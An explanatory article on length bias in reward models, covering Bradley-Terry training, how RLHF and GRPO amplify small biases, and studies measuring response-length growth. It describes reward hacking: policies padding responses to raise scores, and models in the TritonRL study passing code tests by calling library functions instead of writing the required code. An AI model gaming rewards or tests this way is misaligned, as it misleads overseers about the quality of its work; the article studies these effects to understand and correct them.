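# Length bias in reward models and its entanglement with correctness

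## What is length bias in a reward model?

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score for how good the response is. Developers use the score to choose between responses and to train the language models that write them. Length bias is a fault in which a response's length affects its score, regardless of what the response gets right or wrong.

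Suppose a user asks for 15% of 80. One response reads "12". Another explains what a percentage is, converts 15% to 0.15 and, after four sentences, gives the wrong answer, 14. If the reward model scores the first response 1.1 and the second 1.9, it has rewarded length over correctness, and a language model trained on such scores will gradually learn to pad its responses. A reward model can also be biased against length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several newer reward models give wordy responses lower scores, after their developers curated the training data to counter a preference for wordiness.

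### How a reward model learns its scores

A reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the response that a person or another model preferred. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose approach later models followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model. Developers build a reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single score, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$.

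Nobody supplies the correct value of that score. The data record only which response won, so training needs a rule that connects scores to wins. The usual rule, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ as the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

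$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance each. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Write $y_c$ for the response the label favours (the chosen one) and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The loss on a pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

and training adjusts the model to make the average loss small. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, 0.69 when the scores tie and 2.13 when the chosen response trails by two.

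This formula has no term for correctness or length, so any property of the text that helps to predict the label can affect the score. The formula also depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Comparisons therefore fix the reward only up to a separate constant for each prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) includes this point in its explanation of why reward models are hard to correct. It also matters for measuring length bias, because a score of 5 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the first response is better.

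### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This is a way of sampling from the language model and, as Lambert stresses, does not change it. Only the order of the scores within the prompt matters, so if the two highest-scoring responses are equally good but the longer one scores a thousandth of a point higher, the system keeps the longer one.

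In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the scores do change the language model. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. An optimiser with no restraint tends to end up with text that scores well and reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

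$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they give to responses. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. Lambert calls this the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026.

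The policy that does best on this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If the starting model is equally likely to write two equally good responses, and the reward model scores the longer one 0.2 higher, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the ideal trained policy writes the longer response $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as the shorter one. The size of the reward gap therefore matters in RLHF as well as its direction. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies.

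Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a particular algorithm for this kind of training, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning. The policy writes a group of G responses to one prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the response did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

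A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where the rewards barely vary. Suppose four responses are all correct and score 5.00, 5.02, 5.04 and 5.06, from shortest to longest. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 2, 4, 6 and 8. A trivial length bias can therefore drive a full-sized update when nothing else separates the responses. One variant of GRPO omits the division, so small differences in reward stay small.

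### Verifiers, and tasks without one

GRPO can use rewards from any source, and for some tasks a verifier can replace the reward model. A verifier checks a response against a known answer or a test. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical one for competition mathematics, which returns 1 if the last boxed answer in the response is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. Training on such signals is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A 50-word solution and a 500-word solution that reach the right number both get 1, so the verifier itself has no length bias. Length can still affect the reward through the training set-up. The policy in these runs may write at most 3,072 tokens (word pieces), and a solution that hits the limit before it states an answer gives the verifier nothing to match.

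Many requests give a verifier nothing to check a response against. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) follows a common distinction, calling a task verifiable when correctness can be measured against a definitive ground truth and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. The reward for non-verifiable tasks has to come from people or from a model that imitates their judgements. Different annotators give different marks to the same response to the same prompt, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats this disagreement as noise in the reward that no verifier would have.

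The two-way split is useful but oversimplified. Even within mathematics, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) separates problems that a simple matching rule can grade from those where the grader must reason about whether two expressions are equivalent. Tests can check code only for the behavior they cover. *TritonRL* (2025), which trains models to write low-level programs for graphics processors, describes models that passed the tests by calling ready-made library functions instead of writing the required code. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives the example of naming a Dutch footballer, where a list of famous ones would help the checker but would not settle every answer.

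Some questions in economics or history have a reference answer that can be worded in many ways, and these fall further along the line. Advice, explanation and creative writing are at the far end. They are open-ended tasks, meaning that no reference answer settles their quality. Yin and colleagues draw their training prompts from three points on this line: competition mathematics, web questions from many fields, and open-ended chat.

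Developers can also make a task easier to check. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) recasts open-ended material as multiple choice, so that a program can match the response to an option. Another approach, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists as emerging, splits quality into written criteria and has a model check each in turn. Both approaches still depend on judgment, since someone has to choose the options or write the criteria. Placing tasks on a single scale of checkability is also a simplification, and the essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects that "hard to verify" lumps together tasks with little in common. For length, the most important difference between tasks is whether an experimenter can make a response longer and then confirm that it is still correct.

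### Three things that go by the name of length bias

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes length bias as the tendency to give high scores to long responses regardless of how helpful they are. That is a fair description of the concern, but researchers have used the term for at least three different quantities.

One measure of length bias is the pooled correlation between reward and length across responses to many prompts. Another is the within-prompt correlation, which is calculated separately for each prompt's responses and then averaged over prompts. The third is the change in reward when a response gets longer or shorter while its correctness stays the same.

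The first two can be far apart, as in this invented example. Prompt A is "What is the capital of Australia?" and prompt B is "How do I get my house ready for winter?" The policy writes three responses to each.

| Prompt | Length (words) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 |
| A | 40 | 2 |
| A | 60 | 1 |
| B | 300 | 5 |
| B | 400 | 6 |
| B | 500 | 5 |

This reward model does not push a policy to write more, even though the 0.93 correlation between reward and length over all six responses looks like a severe bias. Within each prompt the correlation is exactly zero, because the shortest and longest responses score the same and the middle one scores best. Best-of-N selection would keep the 40-word response to A and the 400-word response to B, neither of which is the longest for its prompt. On both prompts, GRPO would give the middle response an advantage of 1.41 and the other two −0.71.

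The 0.93 correlation comes entirely from the score gap between the two prompts, which preference data don't determine. Subtracting four points from the score of every response to prompt B reduces the pooled correlation to zero, and subtracting eight makes it −0.93. Neither change affects the Bradley-Terry loss, the selected responses, the advantages or the ideal RLHF policy. The pooled correlation is therefore a poor guide to how the reward model behaves in use.

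Real reward models show a milder version of the same gap. Fein and colleagues scored 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, with five reward models. Ignoring sign, the pooled correlation averaged 0.316 and the within-prompt correlation about 0.10. They argue that the within-prompt figure is the relevant one for best-of-N, since selection only ever compares responses to the same prompt. The argument carries over to GRPO, which also compares within a prompt. (Length-controlled win rates, which adjust a model's leaderboard score for the length of its responses, have a related weakness, as they learn the adjustment across all prompts together.)

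The within-prompt correlation is better, but it still mixes the effect of length with the effects of everything correlated with length. Suppose short attempts at a problem skip a step and go wrong. A reward model that scores only correctness will give the longer attempts more, so the correlation will be positive even though the model has no length bias. The correlation can just as easily be zero when the model is biased. Suppose a reward model gives two points for a correct answer and one point for every hundred words, and the long attempts are the wrong ones. A correct 100-word response and a wrong 300-word response both get 3 points, so reward shows no trend with length, although every extra word still raises the reward.

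Removing all correlation between reward and length would be an overcorrection, because some questions need long answers. A reply about winterising a house that covers the pipes, the boiler and the roof is longer than one that covers only the pipes, and it deserves a higher score. To force the correlation to zero, a developer would have to remove the credit for that extra coverage, which would bias the reward model against longer responses that are useful or correct.

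Fein and colleagues set a better target than "global length neutrality". They ask that length make no difference to the reward when the correctness of the answer is fixed, so that wordiness alone never lifts a wrong response above a right one. On RewardBench2, a general test set for reward models, their four newer models have positive pooled rank correlations between reward and length, from 0.27 to 0.47, yet they penalize correct mathematics solutions for being wordy. A developer who relied on the pooled figure would correct these models in the wrong direction.

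From here on, length bias means a change in reward caused by length alone, with correctness and other relevant qualities fixed. The bias is positive if it favours long responses and negative if it favours short ones. Those other qualities matter little in arithmetic but a great deal in open-ended tasks, where a longer reply may be clearer or more complete without being more correct. Even for 15% of 80, a pupil who wants to learn the method may be better off with the four-sentence answer.

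Applying the definition to a user who wants only the number requires a response that wasn't in the opening example, one with the same padding but the correct answer, 12. Suppose the reward model gives it 2.4. The bare "12" scored 1.1, so the padding adds 1.3 points. The padded response ending in 14 scored 1.9, so being correct adds only 0.5.

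## Why do reward models learn to prefer longer responses?

A reward model learns from labels, and in most preference data the longer response wins somewhat more often. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) examined 155,577 votes from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and pick the better response. The shorter response won 40.3% of the votes, though Driss and colleagues note that this does not show that length caused anyone's choice.

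The length difference is even smaller in HH-RLHF, a set of about 169,000 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic released and that many developers have used to train reward models. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that the preferred response is on average 16 characters longer, or just under three words. In most pairs, the two lengths hardly differ. Still, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the preferred responses were generally longer.

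### People and model judges

Larger effects appear when researchers change the length on purpose. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval instructions normally, then concisely, then in detail. When 25 people who work with language models compared these with the normal responses, the concise ones won 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 16.0% and 65.8%, so on this test people chose the concise responses slightly less often than GPT-4 did. But the concise prompt told GPT-4 to keep only the most crucial points, so readers may have wanted the content it left out.

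Experts also tend to prefer longer responses. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 blind comparisons of medical responses from more than 700 clinicians, and the winning responses were systematically longer. The clinicians had also rated both responses in about 5,200 of the comparisons, and in 46% of these they rated the winner no higher than the loser for harmlessness. The model that clinicians preferred most got a failing mark for harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most preferred model.

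The title overstates the case a little. Clinicians chose the response they rated more harmful in only 4% of comparisons, and the one they rated safer in 54%. Longer responses failed on harmlessness much more often than shorter ones (49.7% against 22.6%), but difficult cases probably draw longer responses, and the models did not all face the same cases. Elhassan and colleagues report that "surface" features predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. However, they count completeness and clarity among these features along with length, and a doctor's preference for a complete and clear response is not superficial.

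Developers now get many of their labels from language models, which show a similar preference for longer responses. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight responses to every question. They compared how the same judge rated responses to the same question, adjusting for which model wrote each response and its position in the list. Doubling a response's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking and 0.59 points in the rubric score. In simulated consultations with patients, the gain was between 1.66 and 3.00 places, depending on how many turns the judge saw.

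The adjustment makes it unlikely that longer responses rank higher because better models write more. Longer responses may still deserve their higher rank, because completeness was one of the rubric's five criteria and a longer response can be more complete. Physicians have not finished the review that would show whether they agree with the rankings.

Some of the preference may come from the instructions given to labelers. When Driss and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash relabel the Arena pairs, their prompt asked it to consider depth and detail along with accuracy and relevance. Depth and detail are reasonable criteria, but a labeler that follows the prompt will tend to pick longer responses.

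The evidence conflicts on whether model judges favor length more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated what AlpacaEval's model judge would have preferred if both responses had been equally long. This correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge had not weighed length as people do. But Hu and colleagues found that, for GPT-4's concise responses, the same correction moved the judge away from people, to a win rate of 35.2% compared with 10.8% from people. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests answers to questions about code, found a correlation of only 0.18 between answer length and the gap between model and human scores.

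Most labels favor longer responses, but the size of this preference depends on the judge and the question, and it can reverse. In *ProDS* (2025), the responses that GPT-4 preferred on one set of test instructions were 7% shorter than the ones it rejected.

### Length or information?

Hu and colleagues argue that length is only a surface sign of what judges want. They split the quality that a judge $e$ sees in a response $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

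$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

The first part, $D$, is desirability, which Hu and colleagues define as the probability that the judge accepts the response. It covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and by definition does not depend on length. The second part, $H$, is information mass, the amount of information in the response. It normally grows with length, and they measure it as conditional entropy, which rises with new content but not with repetition.

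To test desirability, they had GPT-4 write responses that were biased, illogical, self-contradictory or toxic but carried about as much information as its ordinary ones. Each of these types won far fewer than half of its comparisons with the ordinary responses, while responses written to be logical won more than half.

In one of these tests, Hu and colleagues pasted the same response three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. With GPT-4 as judge, the tripled response lost to the original more often than it won. A judge that rewarded length alone would have preferred the tripled response. However, the result doesn't rule out a length bias, because GPT-4 may have raised the response's score for length and then lowered it more for the obvious repetition. Llama3-70B also favoured the original, but the much smaller Llama3-8B favoured the tripled response.

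To test information mass, they had GPT-4 answer the same instructions within five length ranges and compared the results with its ordinary responses, which average 364 words.

| Average length (words) | Win rate | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 0.506 |
| 355 | 47.3% | 0.576 |
| 541 | 62.6% | 0.605 |
| 708 | 71.2% | 0.622 |
| 913 | 67.0% | 0.635 |

The win rate rises with information up to about 700 words. Beyond that length, it drops even though entropy keeps rising, so the judge does not always prefer responses with more information.

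The decomposition rests on some strong assumptions. It treats quality as a sum, so a response could make up for being wrong by saying more. It adds a probability to an entropy, although the two have no common scale. It also assumes that desirability doesn't change with length, which the last row of the table casts doubt on. Hu and colleagues explain the drop by saying that very long responses become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. Correctness depends on length even more clearly, since a response that makes twenty claims has more chances to be wrong than one that makes five. Entropy also doesn't measure truth, so a page of fluent fabrication can have high entropy.

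The split still usefully describes two reasons for choosing a long response. A judge may prefer the length itself, or something that usually takes more words to provide.

### What the training loss rewards

Hu and colleagues could start to pull the two reasons apart because they could rewrite responses at will. A reward model in training has only the pairs and the labels. To see what it can learn from them, write the reward as a quality score plus a coefficient times length:

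$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + a\,\ell(y)$$

Here $q$ is the quality score, $\ell$ is the length in hundreds of words and $a$ is the coefficient that training has to set. For one labelled pair, let $\Delta q$ and $\Delta \ell$ be the chosen response's quality score and length minus those of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss is then $-\log\sigma(\Delta q + a\,\Delta\ell)$, and its gradient with respect to $a$ is

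$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = -(1-p)\,\Delta\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(\Delta q + a\,\Delta\ell)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the response that won. Training moves $a$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Every pair with a longer winner therefore pushes $a$ up, and every pair with a shorter winner pushes it down. The push is strongest where $p$ is small, that is, where the reward model expected the other response to win.

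At the start of training, suppose that $a$ is zero and the quality score cannot yet tell good responses from bad. Then $p$ is one half for every pair, and the average gradient is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta\ell]$$

If the chosen responses are longer on average, this derivative is negative, so the loss falls as $a$ rises above zero. For the average length difference of 2.87 words in HH-RLHF, the derivative is about −0.014. This is small, but nothing in the loss counteracts it.

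The gradient depends on which response won and how long the two responses were, but not on why the annotator chose the winner. One group of annotators may like the look of a long response, while another likes thorough responses, which happen to need more words. If both groups pick the same winners, their labels and gradients will be identical.

Suppose the responses in each pair differ by 100 words and the longer one wins 60% of the time, which is close to the split on Arena. While the quality score is uninformative, the loss is lowest at $a = \ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points per hundred words. This lowers the average loss only from 0.693 to 0.673. But a response with 300 extra words gains 1.22 points, and the reward model predicts a 77% chance that it beats an equally good shorter one, even though no annotator saw a gap that large. A real reward model doesn't have to extend the trend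 linearly, and the fall in win rate beyond 700 words suggests that it shouldn't.

A perfect quality score would solve the problem for the second group of annotators. Take two responses and suppose that $q$ captures everything these annotators care about, so that $\sigma(\Delta q)$ is exactly the share $p$ of them who choose the first. With $a$ at zero, the first response wins a share $p$ of the labels and contributes $-(1-p)\Delta\ell$ to the gradient each time, where $\Delta\ell$ is now the first response's length minus the second's. The second wins the rest and contributes $+p\,\Delta\ell$. The average is

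$$-p(1-p)\,\Delta\ell + (1-p)\,p\,\Delta\ell = 0$$

and the loss gives no reason to reward length. For the first group no such escape exists, because length is part of what they want and a quality score that ignores it will always mispredict them.

In practice the network has to learn $q$ from the same labels, and thoroughness or accuracy is much harder to detect than length. If the part of quality that $q$ misses tends to come with extra words, the length term absorbs its effect. A real reward model also doesn't separate the two terms, because it is one network with one output. Since $q + a\ell$ equals $(q + b\ell) + (a-b)\ell$ for any number $b$, what looks like the quality score can include a length effect without changing the loss.

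A reward model can also learn to prefer shorter responses if they usually win in its training data. Driss and colleagues tried several methods for selecting the most useful training examples for science and coding questions. When one of them, TracIn, kept only a tenth of the Arena pairs, the shorter response won in 80.6% of those that remained. If the length gaps are about as large when the shorter response wins as when the longer one does, training on that selection pushes a reward model towards penalising length. The reward model trained on this selection performed badly, with a test loss of 1.739, far above the 0.693 that comes from giving every response the same score. Driss and colleagues leave open whether length contributed. Still, filtering can reverse a dataset's length preference, which is one possible explanation for the newer reward models that penalise wordy responses.

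### The causal account

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) at Fudan University gave an early causal account of the problem. In their diagram, the reward that annotators' choices reveal depends on the content of the prompt and response, which is what ought to matter, and on length, which they call a confounding factor. Length and content can be correlated because they have a common cause, or because of how developers collected the data, for instance if annotators tend to favour longer text. The diagram also includes the annotators' other prejudices and mistakes.

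A reward model that fits such labels learns both influences, and Shen and colleagues explain why a standard test may not reveal this. If developers test on a held-out part of the same dataset, length also predicts the preferred response there, so a reward model that relies on length can score almost perfectly. The failure appears later, when the policy writes responses unlike those in the data.

Their evidence was a plot of reward against length for 4,000 responses, which they scored with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. Longer responses clearly got higher scores. Oprea and Bâra later found a length difference of less than three words in this kind of data. The plot cannot show that training magnified a tiny preference into a large one, because it pools responses to many different prompts.

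Length is also an unusual confounder because anyone can measure it by counting words. But the data lack a measure of quality separate from length. The diagram shows two routes by which length could come to predict the label, but without such a measure we can't tell how much of the preference comes from each.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose that training a reward model compresses many human criteria into one number, and that easily detected cues, such as wordiness, survive this compression best. If the labels come from another model, the reward model also inherits that model's biases.

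*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested more closely whether reward models exaggerate the correlation between length and labels that Singhal and colleagues had found in preference data. A language model rewrote responses to be wordier while keeping their other features the same, and the reward models tested preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The paper ran the same test for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Averaged over all five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

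That average does not isolate length, and even the figure for length needs some care, because the longer response can also contain more information. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the short version says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The wordy version is badly written, but it adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol.

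### Length as evidence of quality

If longer responses really are better on average, a reward model that gives credit for length is partly justified. It has to predict which response a person will prefer, but it cannot check most of a response's content, and length is one of the few clues that are always available. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the preference may arise because length is a sign of comprehensiveness. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), an experiment with lawyers, the response designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs.

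Oprea and Bâra measured how much length helps a reward model predict preferences on HH-RLHF. Their model picked the preferred response in 72% of pairs when it used only the text, and in 75% when it also used length. Adding a toxicity score helped more, raising the figure to 78%. The gain from length is surprisingly large for a dataset in which preferred and rejected responses differ in average length by under three words. This may be partly because their model lets length interact with the content of the text, so extra words can count for a response in one conversation and against it in another. An average over the whole dataset would hide such effects.

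So a developer who removes all influence of length from a reward model may make it worse at predicting what people want. This is a reasonable concern and one reason why some corrections for length depend on the query.

The reply justifies using length as evidence of qualities that the reward model cannot detect, but it does not justify length bias, which means rewarding length even when those qualities are the same. Length is good evidence only when responses are long for the usual reason, that their writers had more to say. Pasting a response three times adds length without adding content, yet Llama3-8B still preferred the repeated version.

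## What happens to length when a model is trained on the reward?

A length bias that barely affects any single comparison can still change how a policy writes, because training rewards extra length on every prompt. The ideal RLHF policy, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, shows how large this change can be.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that no other policy does better. For one prompt and any policy $\pi$,

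$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy and $Z$ is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one. The left side is what RLHF maximises. On the right only the last term depends on $\pi$, and since a divergence is never negative, the best choice is to make it zero by setting $\pi$ equal to $\pi^*$.

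### How a small bias grows

Suppose that the lengths of the starting model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. Let the reward be $r = g\ell + u$, where $\ell$ is the length in tokens, $g$ is the reward per extra token and $u$ is everything else the reward model responds to. If $u$ is independent of length, it has no effect on the distribution of lengths, and the ideal policy's lengths follow

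$$p^*(\ell) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2s^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{g\ell}{\beta}\Big) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\ell-\mu-gs^2/\beta)^2}{2s^2}\Big)$$

This is the same bell curve, moved to the right by $gs^2/\beta$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $g$ is 0.002 points per token, $s$ is 80 tokens and $\beta$ is 0.1. The mean length then rises by 0.002 × 6,400 / 0.1, or 128 tokens. A response that is 50 tokens longer gains 0.1 points, so under the reward model it has a 52.5% chance of beating an equally good shorter one. Few people would notice this bias in a set of scores, yet the average response after training is longer than about 95% of those the starting model wrote.

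Halving $\beta$ doubles the growth. The spread of lengths has an even larger effect because it is squared in the formula. If the starting model's responses varied by only 20 tokens instead of 80, the same bias would add 8 tokens. Real training runs stop before they reach the ideal policy, and they cap the length of responses, so the formula is useful for understanding what drives growth but not for predicting the growth in a particular run.

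Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. Their subject is a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but the theorem covers any measurable feature of a response. Applied to length, it implies that under a strong drift penalty

$$\text{change in mean length} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\ell, r)}{\beta}$$

where the covariance is over the starting model's responses to one prompt. In the example above the covariance is $gs^2$, which gives 128 tokens again.

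Like the within-prompt correlation, this covariance includes the effect of any quality that correlates with length, so longer responses after training don't prove that the reward model has a length bias.

Best-of-N selection also lengthens responses, but other differences between the responses affect the reward too, which weakens the effect. If length and reward are jointly normal, keeping the best of eight responses raises the mean length by $1.42\,\rho s$, where $\rho$ is the within-prompt correlation between length and reward and $s$ is the within-prompt standard deviation of length. If $s$ is 80 tokens and $\rho$ is 0.10, about the average that Fein and colleagues measured, the increase is about 11 tokens.

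### The founding study

Researchers had known since 2020 that RLHF makes responses longer, but they mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) were the first to examine the cause in depth, in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual RLHF algorithm, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, labeled by people. Stack contains answers to technical questions, with labels derived from upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model was told to write a better and a worse response, so its labels are synthetic.

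| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Within-prompt correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
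| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The first two rows show that the data only mildly favored longer responses, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. On WebGPT, the longer response won only 55.7% of pairs, yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the reward closely tracked length. The reward model was also not very accurate, matching the human label in 61.5% of pairs.

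To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. A policy that had learned to write better responses would score higher within the bands. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer responses. On Stack, a larger share of the gain came within bands, perhaps because responses were already close to the length limit before training.

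The method has three weaknesses. Few WebGPT or Stack responses from before and after training fell in the same length bands, although a second run with a stronger drift penalty had more overlap and still put the WebGPT share at only 15.1%. The bands also pool responses to different prompts, whose scores are not strictly comparable. Finally, "gain through length" includes any real improvement that needed more words. In one example, the untrained policy says that a magnet can separate paper cups from plastic cups. The trained policy correctly picks iron and aluminium nails, then adds a long explanation that contains errors.

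In the best-known experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone. The reward, $1 - |\ell/L - 1|$, is highest when the response length $\ell$ equals a target $L$ of 156, 250 or 120 tokens, depending on the dataset. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting policies to the starting model about as often as it preferred policies trained on a learned reward to that same model.

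An annotator preference for long responses can't be the whole explanation, because sampling eight responses from the starting model and keeping the longest gave longer text on WebGPT and RLCD but win rates of only 48% and 52%. Training for length must have changed the content as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty ruled out repetitive padding and so pushed the policy towards more descriptive responses. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

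### Looking for the source

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop the growth, first by changing PPO and then by changing the reward model. In PPO, they tripled the drift penalty, rescaled the rewards, penalized length, and dropped overlong responses from training. These changes often made responses shorter than ordinary PPO did, but responses were always longer than before training. The last two changes also stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets.

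The formula above predicts that tripling the drift penalty should cut length growth to a third. Growth fell from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT but only from 54 to 47 on Stack, and it rose slightly on RLCD, from 35 to 38. The length limit may explain the result on Stack but not on RLCD, so something besides the strength of the penalty determined the final lengths in these runs.

Changes to the reward model had stronger but less consistent effects. One change was to balance the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length gap. On Stack, this lowered the within-prompt correlation from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained on the new reward model averaged 148 tokens per response, down from 203 before training, and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was only 52.6% accurate, barely better than chance.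 On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the data no longer favoured longer responses.

Another change added pairs in which the losing response came from an unrelated prompt. This teaches a reward model to check relevance, and it lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without hurting accuracy. Stack policies trained this way still produced responses of 256 tokens, but they won 58% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

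Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap between chosen and rejected responses during training to find out why balancing did not work well on RLCD. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, meaning the reward model had learned little from them. The chosen response was usually the longer one in pairs the model confidently got right, and the shorter one in pairs it confidently got wrong. A small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the chosen response, seems to influence the reward model far more than its share of the data would suggest.

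Singhal and colleagues conclude from this that reward models are the main source of length growth. The evidence from Stack is good, since changing the preference data reversed the growth and no change to PPO did. Two of their side experiments are also consistent with their conclusion. The scores of a reward model trained to prefer harmless responses had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO on that model did not lengthen responses. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, still lengthened responses on all three datasets, which suggests that the preference data cause much of the problem.

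### Does this hold for recent reward models?

Policies still produce longer responses when trained on recent reward models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models using GRPO and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model from 2025. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests, Qwen3-8B's average response doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Qwen3-4B's responses also doubled in length. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 66.6 to 85.8, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 40.1% to 33.9%, so it appeared to improve only on the benchmark that didn't adjust for length. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also reports that response length can rise quickly during RLHF.

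The near-total dominance of length on WebGPT does not generalize well. Fein and colleagues measured an average within-prompt correlation of about 0.10, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 found in 2023. The two studies used different prompts and policies, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a reward model that mostly measures length now looks like the exception.

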